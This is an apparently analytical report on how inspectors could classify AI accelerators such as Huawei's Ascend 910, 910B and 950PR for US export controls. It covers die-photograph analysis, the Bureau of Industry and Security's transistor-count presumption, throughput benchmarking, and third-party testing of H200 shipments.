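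### Inferring the number of multipliers

Without Huawei's slides, an analyst would have to estimate the number of multipliers from the size of the matrix unit. For example, the matrix unit of the Ascend 310, a smaller Huawei chip on a 12 nm process, also has 4,096 multipliers and measures 3.08 by 1.73 millimetres (5.33 square millimetres).

Suppose the analyst knows the 310 well and wants to estimate how many multipliers the 910's matrix unit has. To find how much the 910's newer process shrinks a circuit, the analyst compares the two chips' vector units, which do simpler arithmetic on rows of numbers. The vector unit takes up 2.16 square millimetres on the 310 and 0.9 on the 910, a factor of 2.4. At that scale, a matrix unit with 4,096 multipliers should measure about 2.22 square millimetres on the 910. The real one measures 1.92, which suggests about 3,540 multipliers, 14 percent below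 the true count.

The analyst could still reach the right answer, because designers prefer regular grids and 16 × 16 × 16 is the obvious one near 3,540. But this correction depends on knowing the designer's habits. A new type of multiplier, or a unit that also handles longer numbers, could change the area without changing the number of multipliers.

Smaller design changes can be invisible in die photographs. Ahmad and Wagner compared photographs of the smallest processor cores in Huawei's Kirin 9020 and 9030 and could not see any design difference, yet the newer core did 14 percent more integer work per clock cycle.

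Total die area is a much worse guide to computing throughput than the matrix units are. On the 910, the 32 matrix units together cover 61 square millimetres, about 13 percent of the compute die. The die also holds 16 general-purpose processor cores, video decoders and a large amount of memory.

An error about number formats often matters less. The 910 performs 512 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, which gives the same TPP, 4,096, as its 16-bit speed. The analyst would get the wrong TPP only if halving the bit length did not double the speed.

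### The Ascend 910B

The 910B is a better test, because Huawei published no annotated photograph of it. According to Tom's Hardware, the photographed compute die has 25 cores and measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 666 square millimetres, which is 46 percent larger than the original. CSET had worked from documents alone, which showed that the chip had 20 to 25 active cores. The photograph supports neither of the explanations CSET suggested, which were that Huawei had kept a die of similar size with 32 cores and switched off the faulty ones, or that it had moved to a smaller die.

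Part of the growth is memory. CSET reports that the cache shared by all the cores increased from 32 to 192 megabytes. At the cache densities of the two Kirin processors, the extra 160 megabytes would take up 50 to 60 of the additional 209 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware thought a less dense SMIC process was a more likely cause of the rest than larger cores. That explanation became less convincing when TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910B, although nobody has shown which foundry made the die in the photograph.

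Kurnalsalts labelled the cores "New DaVinci" because they did not match the old type. An analyst with only the photograph could count the cores correctly but still put the chip in the wrong class by assuming 4,096 multipliers per core and the original clock of 1.0 GHz. Those assumptions give an estimate of 205 teraFLOPS, with a TPP of 3,277 and a density of 4.9, which is in the lower tier. Huawei's documents list the fastest 910B at 400 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 6,400, well inside the upper tier.

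CSET reproduces Huawei's figures for the 910B by multiplying 8,704 operations per core per cycle by the number of active cores and the clock rate. The matrix unit accounts for 8,192 of those operations. The other 512 match two vector units at 256 operations each, the rate that Liao and colleagues give for the original vector unit. With 25 active cores, the clock rate has to be about 1.84 GHz to reach 400 teraFLOPS.

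Most of the analyst's error therefore comes from the clock, but some comes from a change in how Huawei calculates its ratings. Huawei left the vector units out of the first 910's rating but included them in the 910B's. CSET estimates that this change explains 20 teraFLOPS of the 80-teraFLOPS difference between the two generations' best models. That estimate looks too high, since one vector unit per core at the rate in Huawei's slides would add only 10 teraFLOPS to the original's 320.

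The formula also exposed errors in Huawei's documents. They listed a clock speed of 1.65 GHz for the 910B3, a model with 20 active cores, but at that speed the formula gives 287 teraFLOPS instead of the stated 313. A clock speed of 1.8 GHz gives 313, so CSET concluded that 1.65 was a mistake. Such checks can reveal contradictions in a maker's numbers, but they can't detect numbers that are all understated consistently.

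### Working backwards from the threshold

Since the clock speed is the largest unknown, an inspector could calculate how fast the chip would have to run to enter a higher class and then judge whether that speed is plausible. The table does this for the upper tier of the 2023 rule, counting only the matrix units and the area of the compute die.

| Chip | Active cores | Clock needed for the upper tier (GHz) | Documented clock (GHz) |
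|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910B1, first version | 25 | 1.20 | about 1.84 (calculated) |
| Ascend 910B4 | 20 | 1.503 | 1.5 or 1.65 |

The first two are easy to classify. An inspector who knew that Huawei had run the original at 1.0 GHz would readily accept that it could exceed 0.64 GHz.

The 910B4 is much harder to classify. Some of Huawei's documents give its clock speed as 1.5 GHz and others as 1.65 GHz. At 1.5 GHz it would miss the upper tier by 0.2 percent, and at 1.65 GHz it would exceed the threshold by about 10 percent. CSET prefers the higher figure because it comes closer to Huawei's stated 280 teraFLOPS. If the vector units also count, the chip is in the upper tier at either speed. A photograph of the die can't establish the clock speed or whether the vector units count, and it would show 25 cores although the product uses only 20.

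### The American presumption based on transistor count

Foundries can struggle to tell how fast a chip will be, even though they have the complete design file, which specifies every shape on the die. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave this as one reason for changing its rules in January 2025. Contracts may also forbid a foundry from analysing the file. The Bureau wanted properties that companies in the supply chain could verify, so it chose the process node and the number of transistors.

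The US Bureau of Industry and Security has used transistor count as a warning sign. From October 2023, foundries were supposed to investigate any order for a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance thresholds, so a customer could stay under 50 billion and misstate the chip's speed.

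Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip belongs in the upper tier and is meant for data centres if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or has non-planar transistors. The company can overcome the presumption without a transistor count by providing a datasheet or other statement of TPP and performance density from a designer that the Bureau has approved or that qualifies as "authorized".

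Under the other two routes, either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or a packaging company on the Bureau's approved list does. Whichever company packages the chip must attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text doesn't mention 2028, so read literally, the higher limit lapses for that year, though the drafters presumably meant 35 billion to continue.

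The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the count by a simple formula:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process node × die area

The limit applies to the total for the finished package. The Bureau acknowledges that the formula may give a number well above the true one. If the formula's result is close to the limit, the Bureau lets companies use standard software to count the transistors in the design file.

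The presumption is still in force, with two changes in 2026. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as authorized without applying for approval if they supplied information for the foundry to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That arrangement was due to end on 13 April, but the Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this to 31 December. After that, only designers that have applied for approval remain authorized, and only for 180 days.

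Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule then narrowed the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Those designers could never use the datasheet route, so the change must affect the routes based on transistor count. The Bureau announced no new transistor limits in its summary.

### Testing the 30 billion limit

The formula needs only the die area and the process node, so an inspector could apply it to a foreign chip without knowing anything about its cores. Ahmad and Wagner calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3, at which 30 billion transistors would take up about 265 square millimetres. The same number would take up about 279 square millimetres on TSMC's N6, which has a density of 107.7 million per square millimetre.

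The table applies the formula to several dies. The Ascend rows use the N6 density as a stand-in for related 7 nm processes, and the Kunpeng row uses 137.8 million, roughly the density of TSMC's N5.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Approximated count (billions) | Against 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030, phone processor | 140 | 15.9 | below |
| Ascend 910, compute die | 456 | 49 | above |
| Ascend 910B, compute die | 666 | 72 | above |
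| Kunpeng 930, one compute die | 252 | 35 | above |

The phone chip passes easily and both accelerators fail, as intended. The Ascend 910's compute die, with 49 billion transistors, would have been just under the old warning level, even though the chip is in the upper tier.

Whether the phone chip passes depends on how "density" is interpreted. The Bureau defines it as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimetre, but does not specify the kind of circuit. If the figure for N+3's densest memory cells is used, an estimated 230 million transistors per square millimetre, the Kirin 9030 would be counted as having 32 billion transistors and would fail. Ordinary logic density seems a more sensible measure, but an agreement would have to specify it.

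The formula tends to overestimate the transistor counts of large accelerators. With the N6 density, it gives 89 billion transistors for Nvidia's A100, which has 54 billion. An overestimate can send a harmless chip for further checks, but it doesn't let a controlled one through.

### Large chips that are not accelerators

The Kunpeng 930 in the table is a Huawei server processor. Zuhair's *Teardown Reveals Huawei’s Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930* describes it as a TSMC 5 nm product with 120 general-purpose cores and 364 megabytes of cache. At six transistors per bit, the memory cells of that cache alone would need about 18 billion transistors. One compute die exceeds the limit of 30 billion transistors by itself, and the package also contains a 312-square-millimetre input-output die. The chip is still not an AI accelerator, because general-purpose cores have far fewer multipliers for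 their size than matrix units do.

Phone processors are also getting close to the transistor limit. Kurnal's *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (2025) puts that chip at 30 billion transistors, with a question mark, and its predecessor at 29.1 billion. MediaTek can avoid the problem by relying on its own datasheet, because it is on the Bureau's list of approved designers. A less established company with an identical chip would have to wait for the limit to rise in 2027 or obtain approval. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that exporters could be refused permission to ship chips below the performance thresholds simply because no acceptable party can vouch for them.

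Inspectors of a rival state's chips would have more trouble using a list of approved designers, because the Bureau does not accept companies headquartered in China. Without such a list, a transistor limit would flag every large server processor and, before long, many phone processors. Inspectors would have to clear these chips another way, such as by looking for matrix units in a photograph of the die.

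### Small chips and chiplets

A chip with relatively few transistors can still be in a high capability class. A smaller version of the Ascend 910 with the same throughput per square millimetre would enter the upper tier at a TPP of 1,600, with a die of 178 square millimetres and about 19 billion transistors. The chip would legally be controlled, but a packaging company could truthfully attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

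Newer designs get more throughput from each transistor, which widens the gap. Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors on its compute die and a TPP of 15,832. At that ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, enough for the upper tier on throughput alone. Fixed overheads such as memory connections would probably reduce this somewhat, but the Bureau still seems too confident that a product under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

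Designers can also divide a large circuit into chiplets, small dies that work together in one package. Four quarters of a 910B die would each measure 166 square millimetres and have about 18 billion transistors, so each would fall under the transistor limit alone, although the package would have 72 billion. The American rule avoids this problem by counting the transistors in the whole package. Tom's Hardware has reported rumours of an Ascend 910D with four compute dies of 665 square millimetres, but each of those dies would be far over the limit on its own.

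An inspector cannot know the total until the dies are packaged. Even after accurately measuring every die in a shipment of loose 166-square-millimetre dies, the inspector would not know whether the buyer will package them singly or in fours. If the buyer packages them singly and mounts many on one board, each product stays under the transistor limit. The performance density test could still cover them, but applying it requires the throughput, and therefore the clock rate.

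## Measuring throughput by running the chip

Running a chip shows an inspector how fast its clock runs and how many of its cores respond, neither of which a photograph of the die can show. A performance test also leaves the chip intact. Its main weakness is that the measured throughput is often far below what the chip could do, though hardly ever above it.

### A test from start to finish

The inspector mounts the board in a server that can power and cool it, then installs the maker's software. This includes a driver that lets the operating system control the board, a compiler that translates programs into the chip's instructions, and libraries of mathematical routines. The inspector should record the version of each, because the software can affect the result. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested two servers with identical Nvidia B300 accelerators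 and found that one took 2.1 times as long as the other to begin answering a prompt. They traced the whole difference to an unfinished build of the program that ran the language model.

The maker's status tool then prints the product's name, memory, and current power draw and temperature. The driver reports 179 gibibytes for an Nvidia B200, which matches the 192 gigabytes Nvidia advertises because a gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte.

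For the main test, the inspector multiplies large grids of numbers and times the work. Multiplying a grid of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations. If all three are 8,192, that is about 1.1 trillion operations, and a chip that finishes in 1.53 milliseconds has run at about 720 teraFLOPS. The inspector repeats the test for every number format, because the highest TPP among them is the one that counts, and for many grid sizes, because the chip runs faster on some than on others.

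Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, used this size and four others taken from the training of a Meta language model. They let the chip warm up, cleared its cache between runs and took the median result. They filled the grids with random numbers resembling those in a real model, because the values affect the speed. The chip uses less power when the numbers make fewer transistors switch, which can let the clock run faster.

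These choices are right for predicting how fast a customer's programs will run. But an inspector wants the highest rate the chip can reach, so it makes sense to keep the fastest run, leave data in the cache and choose input values that keep power use low. Patel and colleagues criticised another benchmark for reporting the maximum and not clearing the cache. Neither practice would be a problem in an inspection, because the chip did perform the operations at the measured rate, as long as each run is long enough for timing errors not to matter.

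To measure memory bandwidth, the inspector copies an array much larger than the chip's caches and divides the bytes moved by the time taken. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, loaded data into a B200's cores in several ways, and with one common method the bandwidth levelled off at about 6,600 gigabytes per second. That is 82 percent of the nominal bandwidth of about 8,000, and 1.5 percent above the limit of 6,500 set in January 2026. The measurement alone would therefore put the B200 over the limit if the inspector could be sure that none of the data came from a cache.

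During every run, the inspector logs the clock rate, power and temperature. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this automatically. It runs each test program inside a collector, so the readings cover exactly the duration of the test, and it records the server's state beforehand.

The log should include the power limit, which the server's owner can change. According to *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), an Nvidia H100 trained models about 3.5 times as fast with a 700-watt limit as with a 200-watt limit. Lowering the limit before an inspection could therefore make an H100 look like a much weaker chip. In the same study, low limits could not be reliably enforced on AMD's MI300X, so the inspector should log the power the chip actually draws as well as the limit.

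Whole AI programs are a poor substitute for matrix multiplication when measuring a chip's throughput. In tests by Zand and colleagues, the B300 was 21 percent faster than the older B200 on one image-recognition model but 5.6 times slower on another. Someone who tested only the second model would have wrongly ranked the B200 higher. The B300 drew 95 percent of its rated maximum power on the first model but only 36 percent on the second, so it must have spent much of the second test waiting between small pieces of work.

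### How far the measured rate falls below the peak

A chip can't perform more operations than its units and clock allow, so any rate it achieves is a lower bound on its peak throughput. Software can, however, push the calculated rate above the true peak in two ways. A library could use a shortcut such as Strassen's method, which replaces eight block multiplications with seven, and the formula above would then count operations the chip had skipped. A library could also, without warning, use numbers with fewer bits than the inspector asked for, although the larger rounding errors in the results would reveal this.

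The gap between the measured rate and the peak varies widely. The table combines the 2024 tests by Patel and colleagues with more recent ones. The figures for AMD's MI300A come from *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026), except the peaks, which are AMD's ratings. Xue, Yang and colleagues measured the Huawei chips in *Ascend to Science* (2026).

| Chip | Format | How tested | Measured (teraFLOPS) | Peak (teraFLOPS) | Share of peak |
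|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 16-bit | library | 720 | 989.5 | 73% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 8-bit | library | 1,280 | 1,979 | 65% |
| AMD MI300X | 16-bit | library, custom build | 620 | 1,307 | 47% |
| AMD MI300A | 16-bit | library | 565 | 981 | 58% |
| AMD MI300A | 16-bit | single instructions | 769–822 | 981 | 78–84% |
| AMD MI300A | 8-bit | library | 1,080 | 1,961 | 55% |
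| AMD MI300A | 8-bit | single instructions | 1,520–1,596 | 1,961 | 78–81% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 16-bit | matrix multiplication | 259 | 295 | 88% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, one die | 16-bit | matrix multiplication | 324 | 379 | 86% |

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives similar results for 8-bit integers on an Ascend 910 die, from 77 to 83 percent of peak. These results show that independent researchers can get most of the advertised throughput out of a Huawei chip. The tests differed in method and the 2024 results are old, so Huawei's high shares don't mean that its chips are better designed.

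Part of the gap comes from the peak figures themselves. SemiAnalysis notes that published peaks assume the chip can hold its highest clock rate, which neither AMD's nor Nvidia's systems do under real loads. AMD sells one recent design as the 1,000-watt MI350X and the 1,400-watt MI355X. Their published peaks differ by less than 10 percent, but SemiAnalysis expects a larger difference in use because the MI350X reaches its power limit sooner.

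Software accounts for much of the rest. On the MI300A, AMD's own library reached only about 70 percent of the rate of single instructions on the same chip. A full program that used the library to solve large systems of equations reached at most 61 percent of the library's measured rate.

### Disagreements about the peak

A chip's share of peak depends on which peak figure is used, and researchers disagree on that figure for some Huawei chips. *AscSpMM* (2026) gives the 16-bit peak of the Ascend 910B3 as 313 teraFLOPS, counting both the matrix and vector units, while *AscendFHE* (2026) gives 295, counting only the matrix units. The choice matters when classifying the chip on throughput alone, because the threshold is a TPP of 4,800 and the chip's TPP is 4,718 without the vector units and 5,013 with them.

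For the 910B family, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses a peak of 376 teraFLOPS, compares it with an outside estimate of 400, and assigns an uncertainty of 6 percent. It says Huawei never published specifications for the chip itself. It attributes the estimate of 400 to a teardown by CSET, but CSET worked from Huawei's technical documents. Errors like this can easily make a number seem more authoritative as other publications repeat it.

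Published measurements can be wrong too. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that a B200 reached 96 to 99 percent of its theoretical peak in every format. But one of the paper's tables lists 1,926 teraFLOPS for a common 16-bit format and another lists 482, a quarter as much. The paper also lists 1,514 teraFLOPS for the H200 in that format, 53 percent more than Nvidia's peak for dense matrices. That figure would give the H200 a TPP of about 24,200 and wrongly place it over the limit of 21,000. An inspector who measures a rate above the theoretical maximum should look for a mistake in the test before accusing the maker.

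### When a measured rate settles the class

A measured rate can be enough to put a chip in a higher class, even when its peak is disputed. Xue and colleagues measured 259 teraFLOPS on the 910B, which gives a TPP of at least 4,144. With a compute die of 666 square millimetres, its performance density is at least 6.2. The upper tier starts at 5.92, so the chip belongs there whether or not the vector units count. For the 910C, the 324 teraFLOPS measured on one of its two dies give a TPP of 5,184, which exceeds the 4,800 threshold without the other die.

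Running the chip is much less useful for showing that it is under a limit. In the table, libraries and similar programs reached 47 to 88 percent of the peak. If an unfamiliar chip scored a TPP of 2,000 in such a test, its true TPP could be from about 2,300 to 4,300. The lower tier can start at 2,400, so the inspector would not know the chip's class.

Testing single instructions narrows the range. Chen and Patel gave a B200 hundreds of independent matrix instructions at once, so that its matrix units never waited for work. The chip ran at nearly 100 percent of its peak in every format. With a poorly chosen instruction shape, it reached only half its peak because half of the circuitry was idle. With a good shape but only four instructions in progress, about as many as ordinary programs keep going, it reached at most 80 percent.

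An inspector can combine such a measurement with the formula used for die photographs. Suppose the inspector knows that a 910C die has 25 active cores and a clock rate of 1.85 GHz. A measured rate of 324 teraFLOPS means that each core completed about 7,000 operations per cycle. The design must therefore allow at least that many, and the obvious regular grid above that, 16 × 16 × 16 multipliers, allows 8,192. This gives a peak of 379 teraFLOPS, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' figure.

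This is better evidence than an estimate from the area of the matrix unit, which was 14 percent too low for the first Ascend 910. The inspector still has to assume that the designer used the obvious grid, that every unit responded, and that the chip can't run faster than 1.85 GHz.

### The October 2026 tests of the Ascend 950PR

The most detailed published examination of a running Huawei chip measured delays, not arithmetic. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested one Ascend 950PR with microbenchmarks, small programs that each isolate one property of a chip. The unit had 28 matrix cores and 128 gibibytes of memory. It was variant 9579, one of many Huawei has produced, but Huawei's status tool printed only the name "Ascend950PR". The tool also showed the chip drawing 203 watts at 56 degrees Celsius with no program running.

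The tool lists the memory under the heading "HBM", as Shan and Patel do. That doesn't resolve Epoch AI's doubt about whether the 950PR uses ordinary HBM, because a programmer chose the heading and the software would work the same with a different kind of memory.

Shan and Patel used pointer chasing, in which a program fills memory with a chain of addresses, each giving the location of the next. The chip can't start one load until it has finished the one before, so the time per step is the delay of a single load. They ran several copies at once, each occupying one vector core.

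| Copies running at once | Delay per load (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| up to 18 | about 134 |
| 56 | 182 |
| 64 | 391 |

The delay rises slowly up to 56 copies, as expected when more cores compete for the same memory, and then more than doubles. Shan and Patel interpret this jump as a second wave. The chip has 56 vector cores, so the extra copies have to wait until the first ones finish. Other tests indicated that each matrix core works with two vector cores, so 56 vector cores would correspond to the 28 matrix cores.

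An inspector could count cores this way without relying on the maker's description. To get an exact count, the inspector would have to add copies one at a time, because the delays at 56 and 64 copies alone would fit any number of vector cores from 56 to 63, or 28 to 31 matrix cores.

In another test, Shan and Patel ran the chase separately on every matrix and vector core, through a chain of 128 mebibytes. A core reaches nearby parts of the chip sooner than distant ones, so its profile of delays across addresses depends on its location. They compared the profiles of every pair of cores and found two groups, which matched the two dies. An inspector could therefore learn that the package contains two compute dies, and which cores are on each, without opening or X-raying it.

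They also timed one core while another was busy, either moving data or doing work that needed no memory. The added delay showed which cores share resources, and they used this to draw a diagram of the cores in small groups. They describe the physical positions in the diagram as schematic, so it can't replace a photograph of the die.

Chen and Patel had already used pointer chasing on the B200, whose two-die design Nvidia has made public. They again found two clear groups of cores, separated by an average delay of more than 300 clock cycles. They assigned 39 working pairs of cores to one die and 35 to the other, with some uncertainty about three of the pairs. Because the technique gave the right number of dies for a known chip, its result for the 950PR is more convincing.

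These delays don't give a TPP, but the core count allows a rough estimate. If each matrix core still performs 8,192 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, as in the 910B, 28 cores reach a TPP of 4,800 at 1.31 GHz. Huawei ran the 910B3 at 1.8 GHz, so it would be surprising if the 950PR fell below the upper tier. If each core does more work per cycle, the chip would reach 4,800 at an even lower clock rate. However, the timing tests count only the cores that respond, so they would miss any that Huawei had switched off.

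### Differences between units of the same model

Two chips of the same model rarely perform identically. Small variations in manufacturing affect how much current a die leaks and how fast it can run at a given power. The chip's control circuits constantly adjust the clock to stay within limits on power and temperature, so these variations lead to differences in speed.

| Measured by | Chips | Difference between units | Variation on one system |
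|---|---|---|---|
| Golden and colleagues | more than 20,000 Nvidia accelerators at Meta | 1.6–14.0% | 1.0–6.5% |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | processors and accelerators in three German clusters | up to 5% | within 1% |
| Zand and colleagues | servers with eight B200s or B300s each | up to 14% (B200), 1.1% (B300) | 2–4% |

*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, ran the same matrix multiplications on thousands of accelerators, from the V100 to the H200, and compared the median time on each. It then ran each multiplication 1,000 times on a typical unit. Among the A100s, clock rates for most runs fell within a 500 MHz range, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power. Software temperature limits caused 76 percent of the recorded clock changes.

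Better cooling might therefore remove some of the variation, but Ujeniya and colleagues warn that the relationship between temperature and performance is not simple, since it differed between air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers. The 14 percent difference that Zand and colleagues found can't be attributed to the chips alone, because they compared whole servers under separate management, and the host computers and settings also differed.

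Repeating a test on the same unit doesn't average these differences away. *GEM* (2026) tested Amazon's Trainium, AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's L40, and found that the same accelerators in a server remained the fastest and slowest when the load changed. *PAL* (2024) describes earlier work on five clusters with 400 to 27,000 identical accelerators each, where slow units stayed slow across days and times of day.

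The fastest unit is therefore more informative to an inspector than the average one. Every measured rate is a lower bound, and if all the units share a design and a rated clock, the highest rate among them is a lower bound for the whole model. An inspector who tested only one unit could pick one that is 14 percent slower than the best. The H20 is only 1.3 percent below its threshold, so a 14 percent shortfall could easily hide that a similar chip was over it.

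The inspector can also compare a shipment with this spread. If its units fell into two groups 30 percent apart, ordinary variation would be an unlikely explanation, and the inspector should check whether the boards are the same product.

### Depending on the maker's software

Nearly every test described so far relies on software the chip's maker wrote. Ujeniya and colleagues use the maker's tuned programs where they exist, because portable code reaches only part of the peak. They also read power and temperature with Nvidia's and AMD's tools. Programs written close to the hardware still depend in part on the maker's software. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran wrote their tests in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia's software still had to translate it into the instructions the chip executes.

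The 2024 tests of the MI300X show how much the maker's help can matter. Two standard commands for the same multiplication ran at different speeds because one of them called an older, slower AMD library. AMD fixed this after Patel and colleagues reported it. A senior AMD engineer also prepared a custom software package for them, which took about 60 commands to build from source code. With that package, the chip still reached only 620 of its rated 1,307 teraFLOPS, and it was slower with the standard public release.

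AMD wanted a high score and sent engineers to help. A company whose chip had to stay under a limit would want a low score and could decline to help. It could also supply a driver that slows the chip down, either all the time or only when the driver detects a test program.

Testers of Huawei's chips depend on the company's CANN software platform and Bisheng compiler. Xue and colleagues caution that some of their results reflect the current state of this software and may change as it improves. Programmers also have to manage more of the data movement themselves than on Nvidia's chips, so an inspector would need a specialist. However, more outside code is becoming available. Shan and Patel report that on 30 September 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including a matrix multiplication library. An inspector could compare that library's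 speed with that of Huawei's, though both still need Huawei's driver.

### What an inspector can check independently

An inspector can still get some results without trusting the maker's software. The most important is the arithmetic rate. To measure it, the inspector supplies random matrices, times the chip with an external clock and checks that the answers are correct.

Checking a matrix multiplication takes far less computation than doing it. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the inspector can use Freivalds' check. The inspector picks a random column of numbers x, multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by x. The two final columns must agree, apart from rounding errors, and a wrong C will almost always fail. For matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, the check takes about 0.4 billion operations, compared with 1.1 trillion for the original multiplication,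 so an ordinary laptop can do it.

If correct answers arrive within the measured time, the hardware must have done the work, whatever the driver reports. The inspector has to disconnect the server from any network and make sure that no other accelerator in it can do part of the work. The inspector should also time long sequences of multiplications, because the time spent copying data to and from the board would otherwise lower the measured throughput.

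| Property | Independent check | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate | correct answers, timed with an external clock | at least this rate |
| Memory capacity | fill the memory with random data and read it all back | at least this capacity |
| Memory bandwidth | time the reading of that data on the chip | at least this bandwidth |
| Active cores | find the number of copies at which the delay jumps | the number that respond |
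| Power | a meter on the board's supply cables | the actual power |
| Clock rate | compare the chip's cycle counter with an external clock | the rate, if the counter is honest |
| Maximum throughput | none | nothing |

Power draw is the best clue that software is limiting a chip. Zand and colleagues note that a chip working at its limit uses its full power budget, while one that draws a third of it is idle much of the time. They read the power through Nvidia's software, but an inspector could use a separate meter. If a chip with cooling and power supplies for 1,000 watts never drew more than 400 during a heavy multiplication, the inspector would have good reason to investigate.

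This is only a clue, because a maker could write a driver that wastes power on useless work or fit an oversized cooler. To get an upper bound on throughput, the inspector still has to examine the layout of the die.

### The testing condition in the American rule of January 2026

An exporter seeking case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China or Macau must have a "third-party testing lab" review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the lab to be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. Companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo may not control the lab. The lab may have no financial stake in the exporter, the customer or anyone else involved, and may earn nothing from the sale except its testing fee.

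The laboratory has to confirm the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory inside the package. It does not have to confirm peak power, although the exporter has to declare it. The exporter must also explain any changes to the model's specifications since launch.

The laboratory may choose a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. Having the laboratory pick the sample is sensible, since an exporter could otherwise set aside a few compliant units for testing. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to the Bureau before shipping. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use it lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

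The rule requires confirmation that each property is "at or below" the figure in the licence application, but running a chip gives weaker evidence of a maximum than of a minimum. Suppose the laboratory measures 720 teraFLOPS on an H200, as Patel and colleagues did. Its TPP is then at least 11,520. A chip at the limit of 21,000 would have a peak of about 1,312 teraFLOPS, and 720 is 55 percent of that. The MI300X reached only 47 percent of its peak in the same tests, so a score of 720 alone can't rule out a chip over the limit.

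The laboratory can probably make the task easier by confirming that the goods are H200s, which it can do by counting the cores and measuring the memory, and then calculating the maximum from Nvidia's published specifications. The rule doesn't prescribe a method, so this seems to be allowed. It would not work for a rival state's chip if the laboratory had no specification it could trust.

Sending the chips through an American laboratory also has a financial purpose. The chips are finished in Taiwan, and bringing them into the United States lets the government charge a 25 percent tariff, as *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains. Tang and Tran expect the controls to depend mostly on what officials can audit once the chips are in China, and a test before export can't help with that.

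Few chips went through the process at first. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this small quantity included chips sent to Hong Kong. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, though their account concerns the licences rather than the laboratory tests.

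The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries of H200 chips in August, and most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips. Under the rule, a laboratory should have certified each of these shipments. The certificates go to the Bureau, and the rule doesn't require anyone to publish the sample sizes or measurements.

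## When the silicon can do more than the product sold

The A100's die has 512 matrix units, but Nvidia sells the chip with 432 of them working. If all 512 ran at the rated clock, the TPP would be about 5,900 instead of 4,992. A photograph of the die shows 512 units and a performance test measures 432, so the two methods give different results even if the inspector makes no mistakes. The A100 is over the 2023 line either way, but the class of some other chips depends on whether the switched-off units count.

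### Why one design becomes several products

Makers test finished dies and sort them into products with different ratings, a practice called binning. They do this mainly because large dies often contain defects. Suppose a die has 25 cores, each core has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, and everything else on the die works. Only 7 percent of the dies will have 25 good cores, but 27 percent will have at least 24 and 97 percent at least 20. Selling a 20-core model as well as a 25-core one would therefore cut the share of dies thrown away from 93 percent to 3 percent.

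Some dies with no faulty cores still need too much power at the highest clock rate, so the maker sells them as a slower model.

Huawei's documents show this sorting in the 910B, which has at least four models with 20 to 25 active cores. CSET believes Huawei reduced the top model, the 910B1, from 25 active cores to 24. In the example above, that change would nearly quadruple the number of dies good enough for the top model. The documents for the 910C show a much larger drop, from 50 cores to 24, and CSET took this to mean that Huawei had given up on doubling the 910B's performance. But Xue and colleagues later measured 324 teraFLOPS on one of the 910C's two dies, so Huawei may instead have started listing the cores of a single die.

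Huawei sorts memory as well. Shan and Patel report many variants of the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts, cache sizes and HBM stack heights, though some may be simulated or only for testing. They explain that too few dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei pairs the weaker memory with the weaker dies, whereas Nvidia bins only the compute. The 910B4 looks like an earlier case, with the lowest rated throughput in its family and, according to CSET, two HBM stacks supplying 800 gigabytes per second, while the other models have four stacks supplying 1,600.

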